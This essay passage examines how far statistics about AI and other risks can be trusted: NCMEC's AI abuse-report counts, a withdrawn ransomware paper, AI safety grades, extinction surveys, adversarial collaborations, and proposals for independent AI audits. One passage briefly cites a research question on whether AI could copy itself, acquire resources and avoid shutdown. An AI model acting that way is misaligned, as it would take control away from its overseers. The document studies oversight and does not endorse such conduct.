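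About 380,000 of the 485,000 reports came from Amazon, and none of those was about AI-generated images. Bloomberg found this in a January 2026 investigation, which The Star republished as *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon scanned pictures from the public web before using them to train its AI models. Its software compared them with a database of known abuse images of real children and reported anything that seemed to match.

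Most of the matches were wrong because Amazon had set the software to flag even doubtful resemblances. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) said it had made 1,098,047 reports that year. Its staff had confirmed 4,376 of them, and it had retracted the other 99.6%. This is Amazon's own count, and Amazon has an interest in a low number of confirmed abuse images in its raw training data. NCMEC couldn't check the count because the original reports didn't include the images.

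Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn blames the form as well as Amazon in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. She interviewed NCMEC staff in early 2025 and learned that companies ticked the box for many reasons. A company might mean that a user had made an abuse image with AI, that a user had typed a request for one, or that its own engineers had found an old photograph in training data. NCMEC knew this but didn't explain it when it published the totals. The New York Times ran a correction the next day, saying that the reports included attempts to make images, but Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that this still missed the real explanation.

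The mistake lasted six months mainly because nobody outside Amazon and NCMEC could see what was in the reports. Suspicion about motives doesn't help much here. NCMEC's cause may gain from an alarming number, but Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, and NCMEC's staff still told reporters that Amazon's reports were useless to the police.

Some corrections to the story then went too far. Pfefferkorn concluded that there were very few reports of AI-generated abuse material, relying on an NCMEC official's remark to Bloomberg that other companies had sent few AI-related reports. But OpenAI alone had sent about 75,000 in the first half of the year. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) later gave a breakdown for all of 2025.

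| AI-related reports in 2025 | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1,100,000 |
| Other companies' finds in training data | 12,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users trying to make it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users putting an abuse file through an AI tool without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |
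| Some link to AI, but no detail | 133,000 |
| All reports | 1,500,000 |

The categories add up to about 1.43 million, so roughly 70,000 reports are missing from the breakdown. Excluding Amazon's reports leaves some 400,000, about six times the total for 2024. That figure is the one now being cited. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) warns that it counts tips, not children or images, and that many of the tips don't establish what AI had to do with the case. The rise is probably real, though some of it may come from companies reporting more.

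The box also misses many AI-generated files. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, its staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos among files received between 2023 and 2025, while the companies sending them had labelled only about 11,000. The form therefore led to both overcounting and undercounting. The staff's count is the better guide to AI-generated material because it is based on viewing the files.

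### Eight ransomware gangs

In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, said that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, in which software locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the four authors worked at MIT's Sloan School of Management. The other two worked for Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk and so gains when businesses worry about it.

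The paper's table shows how it reached its figure. It lists 2,811 attacks from 2023 and 2024, classifies eight gangs as AI users, and counts all 2,272 of their attacks as AI-driven, which is 80.83% of the total. If a gang had used a chatbot once to polish an email, this method would count all its attacks in those two years as AI-driven. The largest gang, LockBit, accounts for 815 attacks, and the share falls to 52% if those are not counted as AI-driven.

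The evidence for the labels was poor. For Akira, which accounts for 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page warning that the gang was poised to start using AI in 2025, after the period studied. The paper's summary also says that AI drove the attacks, a stronger claim than the one in the body, which attributes them to gangs that use AI.

Security researchers noticed the paper that autumn. Kevin Beaumont, who tracks many of these gangs, called it "absolutely ridiculous" and said it offered no evidence that they used AI, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). MIT Sloan took the paper down and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title (Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*). Siegel replied that the main points were that AI use in ransomware was growing and that someone should find a way to measure it. Both points may be right, but neither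 supports the figure in the paper's title, which put the share of ransomware attacks using AI at 80%.

The true share is still unknown, and the withdrawal doesn't mean it is zero. Attackers don't publish their methods, and a victim usually can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote the email that let the attackers in. Outsiders could refute this figure quickly because the paper included its list of gangs. If Safe Security had published only the percentage, Beaumont could have doubted it but would have had trouble showing where it came from.

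### Grades for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, publishes an AI Safety Index that gives companies letter grades. For the 2025 editions, its staff chose about thirty indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and preparation for extreme dangers. They collected public documents and sent the companies a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then graded the companies on this evidence, and none got better than a C+ overall.

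Outside graders are a safeguard, but the institute invites them and decides what they grade. Readers can check whether a company has published a safety plan or answered the questionnaire, but not whether a C+ company is less likely to cause a disaster than a D company, because there is no record of disasters to compare with the grades. The index is best read as a guide to what companies disclose and promise, judged by people who mostly think companies should do more. A company that behaves well but publishes little would get a bad grade.

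### The chance of extinction

The most quoted number about AI risk is researchers' 5% estimate of the chance of human extinction. It comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a survey from the autumn of 2023. Grace leads AI Impacts, a research group with ties to people who work on AI safety. Her team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 people answered. Each person was randomly given one of three versions of the extinction question.

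| What might cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The question covers more than extinction, so "a 5% chance of extinction" overstates what the researchers said. The answers are also inconsistent. Respondents gave a higher probability to catastrophe from losing control of AI than to catastrophe from AI advances of any kind, even though the second includes the first. The answers about timing were even further apart. Respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better than people by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks.

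A common objection is that only 15% of the researchers replied, and that worried people were more likely to. If most of the other 85% thought the risk was zero, the true median would be zero. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that the replies were skewed in this way. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median was also 5% among those who had thought little or not at all about the subject. That makes it unlikely that enthusiasts produced the result, though it may also mean that many respondents were guessing.

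The wrong sample can certainly change the answer. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard put nearly the same question to an audience that had chosen to come and hear about the danger. The median answer was around 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

The way people are asked to answer can affect a survey's result even more than the choice of people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked college graduates about the chance of human extinction. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Those who first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X" gave a median of about 1 in 15 million. Grace replies that a researcher who believed the risk was tiny would have typed 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that nobody has repeated the finding.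 She may be right about AI researchers, who are used to numbers, but a survey isn't measuring a settled belief if changing how it asks the question can change the answer by a factor of 750,000.

In 2022 the same institute ran a tournament to see whether argument would bring people closer together. For several months, 169 people debated and forecast threats to humanity, with prizes for accuracy and persuasion. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. By the end, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Individual answers ranged much more widely, from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. Months of debate had hardly changed anyone's mind. (The institute later tried again with a smaller adversarial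 collaboration.)

AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute have both received grants from Coefficient Giving. Grace answers that money for such surveys is easy to find, and that much of it pays respondents about $50 each so that unworried people take part too. The tournament is better evidence of independence, because its 0.38% estimate didn't help the case of a funder that treats AI as one of the world's greatest dangers.

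Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to use it, but we can check the same people's forecasts of nearer events. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to take about 27 years to become able to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published a solution to one of them in September 2026. The tournament's participants also underestimated AI's progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%, but it reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

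These misses are a reason to distrust both groups' sense of how fast AI is moving, especially the superforecasters'. They are much weaker evidence about danger, since AI could advance quickly and still be safe. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who feared extinction most had predicted the near future no more accurately than those who feared it least. In a newer project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute has surveyed experts repeatedly since June 2025 about AI's progress, its use in science and its effects on society. Many of those answers can be checked within a few years. Grace's team surveyed researchers again in 2024, but in October 2025 she was still describing the results as "coming soon", so the familiar 5% comes from people who answered less than a year after ChatGPT appeared.

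## Which procedures make a number more trustworthy, whoever produces it?

People who disagree about AI risk can't wait until 2100 to see whose estimate was right, but they can work out sooner what evidence would change their minds. In an adversarial collaboration, they design a study together and agree on the test before they know the result, so neither side can choose the comparator or cut-off that suits it. This can't correct a mistake that both sides share, and it works only if they can obtain evidence that would favour one view over the other.

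### Two adversarial collaborations

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in spring 2023. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, mostly safety researchers. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid for the project, and its staff suggested some of the worried participants.

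For eight weeks the participants read, argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each tried to summarise the other's view. They estimated the chance that AI would, by 2100, cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
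| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers were due by 2030 and would change their estimates. Suppose a worried participant starts at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to a question will be "yes", which would lower her estimate to 6.2%, while a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the chance of each answer, has to equal her present estimate (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). If it doesn't, she should change her estimate now.

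The project generated about 250 ideas for cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By 2030, the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, which would leave about 95% of their disagreement.

The project was more successful at finding where the disagreement came from. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They even gave similar odds of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being (30% for the sceptics and 40% for the other group).

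The two groups differed much more over timing. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. They also trusted different kinds of argument. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and doubted long chains of theoretical reasoning, while the worried group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived.

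Expectations about the next few years may explain even less now. In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 paper, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

The project's design probably favoured the worried side, if either. The organisers gave the sceptics a reading list on AI risk and arranged question sessions with AI-risk experts, including one from the funder. That makes it harder to blame the funder for the sceptics' low estimates. But the organisers had chosen participants for their strong disagreement, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade.

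A dispute about money and happiness went better. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' everyday happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had asked 33,391 working adults to rate their mood on their phones, found that happiness kept rising above that income. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator.

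Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023, *Income and emotional well-being*) agreed that the phone data were the better measure. They hypothesized that happiness levels off only among an unhappy minority, and used the 2010 result, adjusted for inflation, to set the expected threshold at an income of about $100,000.

The data supported this. Among people at the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope of happiness against the logarithm of income was 1.90 below $100,000 and 0.34 above it, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile, the slope barely changed (1.33 below and 1.21 above), and among the happiest people it was steeper above $100,000. The 2010 study missed this because it used yes-or-no questions, on which high earners averaged 89% of the maximum score for positive feelings. Researchers could use the answers to identify unhappy people, but not to distinguish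 contented people from delighted ones.

This settled why the two studies disagreed, but not whether a pay rise makes anyone happier. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, point out that the analysis did not account for other differences between richer and poorer people. Deaton took no part in the collaboration. The three researchers acknowledged that they were lucky to find such a close match between the two studies.

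They had another advantage over the AI forecasters, because data that could test their explanation already existed. Such data also exist in some disputes over safety numbers. The two teams that reanalysed Roche's Tamiflu trials disagreed mainly about which patients to count, and they could have agreed on that before calculating anything.

There is little evidence on how well adversarial collaborations usually work. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Most thought the work was harder than usual but of high quality, and respondents rarely abandoned their original theory. No one who had quit a collaboration responded, so the survey probably makes the method look better than it is.

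### A checklist that industry helped write

Opponents don't have to work together if they follow the same reporting rules. The RAVE checklist for studies of driverless fleets contains 15 recommendations.

| Recommendation | What it helps prevent or reveal |
|---|---|
| 1. Match both the crashes and the exposure | Comparing different severity thresholds, streets or units |
| 2. Aim for accuracy, then lean towards understating the driverless cars' safety | Resolving doubts in the product's favour |
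| 3. Prefer outcomes that researchers can measure directly | Results that depend on a model |
| 4. Transform the data where direct measures say too little | Ignoring known gaps, such as unreported crashes |
| 5. Quantify the uncertainty | Treating luck as a finding |
| 6. Cite every data source | Figures that nobody can trace |
| 7. Describe the make-up of both datasets | Hidden differences between the groups |
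| 8. Describe the service under study | Applying old results to a different system |
| 9. Document each step of the analysis | Calculations that nobody can repeat |
| 10. State the limitations | Overconfidence |
| 11. Build on earlier work and justify which analyses were run | Selective reporting |
| 12. Ask a clear, specific question | Changing the question to fit the answer |
| 13. Keep conclusions within what the design supports | Exaggerated headlines |
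| 14. Take care when applying findings on minor crashes to severe ones | Claims about deaths based on dented bumpers |
| 15. Give rates as incidents per unit of exposure | Misleading impressions of progress |

The last recommendation matters because Tesla and its critics often quote miles per crash. Going from 1 million to 2 million miles per crash prevents half a crash per million miles driven, while the same increase from 5 million to 6 million prevents only 0.03.

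Seven of the checklist's 15 authors worked for companies developing driverless vehicles (four for Waymo, two for Cruise and one for Torc), so it's reasonable to ask whether the rules favor developers. The second recommendation works against developers because it tells researchers to underestimate the cars' safety when they can't remove a bias. Tesla's "10 times safer" claim fails the first recommendation because it compared airbag crashes with tow-away crashes.

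The omissions are more convenient for developers. Scanlon and colleagues want researchers to describe their methods well enough for someone with the same data to repeat the work, but their 15 recommendations don't include having companies release those data. They also don't include having researchers register their analysis in advance or hide the company's name from whoever decides which crashes count, as the reviewers of the Avandia trial hid which drug each patient had taken.

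The checklist is also voluntary. A study could follow all 15 recommendations and still be wrong if the company left out crashes or, like Cruise, was not fully truthful about one.

### Inspecting the auditors

Another body can also inspect the auditors. American public companies hire and pay the firms that audit their accounts (the auditee-pays model). Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation, to inspect those firms. It inspects them every year if they audit at least 100 public companies, and at least once every three years otherwise.

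The inspectors choose audits mostly because they look risky, but pick a few at random. They judge whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. If the evidence falls seriously short, they record what the PCAOB calls a Part I.A deficiency. The firm sees a draft report and has 30 days to challenge it before the board publishes the final version.

According to the PCAOB, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Those figures overstate the problem across all audits because inspectors look for risky ones. A deficiency means that the auditor lacked the evidence to say the company's accounts were right, not that the accounts were wrong. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates for the six largest firms.

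| Inspected audits with serious deficiencies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The combined rate for the first four firms, known as the Big Four, fell from 20% to 8% in a year. With 64 audits inspected at each firm in 2025, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, so either the audits got much better or the inspectors became more lenient.

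In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who was a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, suspects the second explanation. Extending the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. The PCAOB's new chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at Ernst & Young, whose rate fell the most of the four firms. Kramer admits he is speculating, and as a former employee he may favor the old regime.

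Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the regulator's staff found improvement across a broad range of firms, which fits either explanation. Inspectors still faulted about a third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that they also faulted 66% of the brokerage-firm audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75%.

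The deficiency rate can't settle the argument, because it depends on both the quality of the audits and the strictness of the inspectors. In Gujarat, the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with actual pollution. The nearest equivalent here is restatements, in which companies correct their published accounts. If restatements become rarer over the next few years, the improvement was probably real. Records of which draft findings the board removed would help sooner, but the law keeps them confidential.

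### Levels of assurance for AI

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a body like the PCAOB that oversees AI auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mainly assesses particular systems | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline |
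| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word, and looks at the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out deception serious enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

The AAL labels would make some claims harder to exaggerate. METR's 2025 review, which relied largely on Anthropic's answers to questions, looks like AAL-1. Its November 2026 assessment, for which METR staff worked inside the company, seems closer to AAL-2. By this scale, no AI audit can yet rule out that the company is deceiving its auditor.

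A level such as AAL-2 describes how deeply an auditor looked, but it is weak evidence that the auditor wanted to find problems. A firm that hoped for repeat business could get AAL-2 access and still write a soft report. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose separate rules on independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. Conclusions would also lapse when the facts behind them changed, which matters because a company may release a new model before the review of the last one is finished.

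In a 2025 report on third-party assessment, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes a looser approach in which its member companies use outside assessments where appropriate, alongside their own testing. That leaves each company to decide when an outsider is needed. The report is a useful account of what developers do, but an industry body isn't well placed to judge whether that is enough.

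Large frontier developers can currently decline to be audited, but an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require them to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state law to require this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### What a legal duty leaves open

Gujarat's factories were also legally required to be audited, but the reports were badly wrong while the factories chose and paid their auditors. The same could happen in Illinois if AI developers can choose and pay theirs. Assigning auditors at random would remove most of the incentive to please the client, but only a few organisations can currently assess a frontier model, and many of their staff know people at the AI companies.

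Access to the evidence is a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. That would be better than an evaluator who can't show the evidence to anyone outside the company. But a confidential reader helps the public only if it will say when the published version is misleading, and the argument over the Big Four shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a regulator has become too lenient. Publishing the auditor's methods and a list of what the company removed would at least let other experts judge whether the audit could support its conclusion.

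The proposals give the least detail on what should happen after a bad finding. Withdrawing accreditation punishes an auditor for false reassurance, but it does nothing about a developer that receives an honest, damning report. METR could fault Anthropic's February 2026 report but had no power over a model that was already on sale. Volkswagen, by contrast, faced regulators that could keep its cars off the market, and it explained itself only to them.

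Brundage and colleagues would make audits a condition of government contracts to put some commercial pressure on developers. That would work best if the contract depended on the audit's results. If the contract required only an audit, a developer could meet the condition even if the audit showed that its safeguards didn't work.
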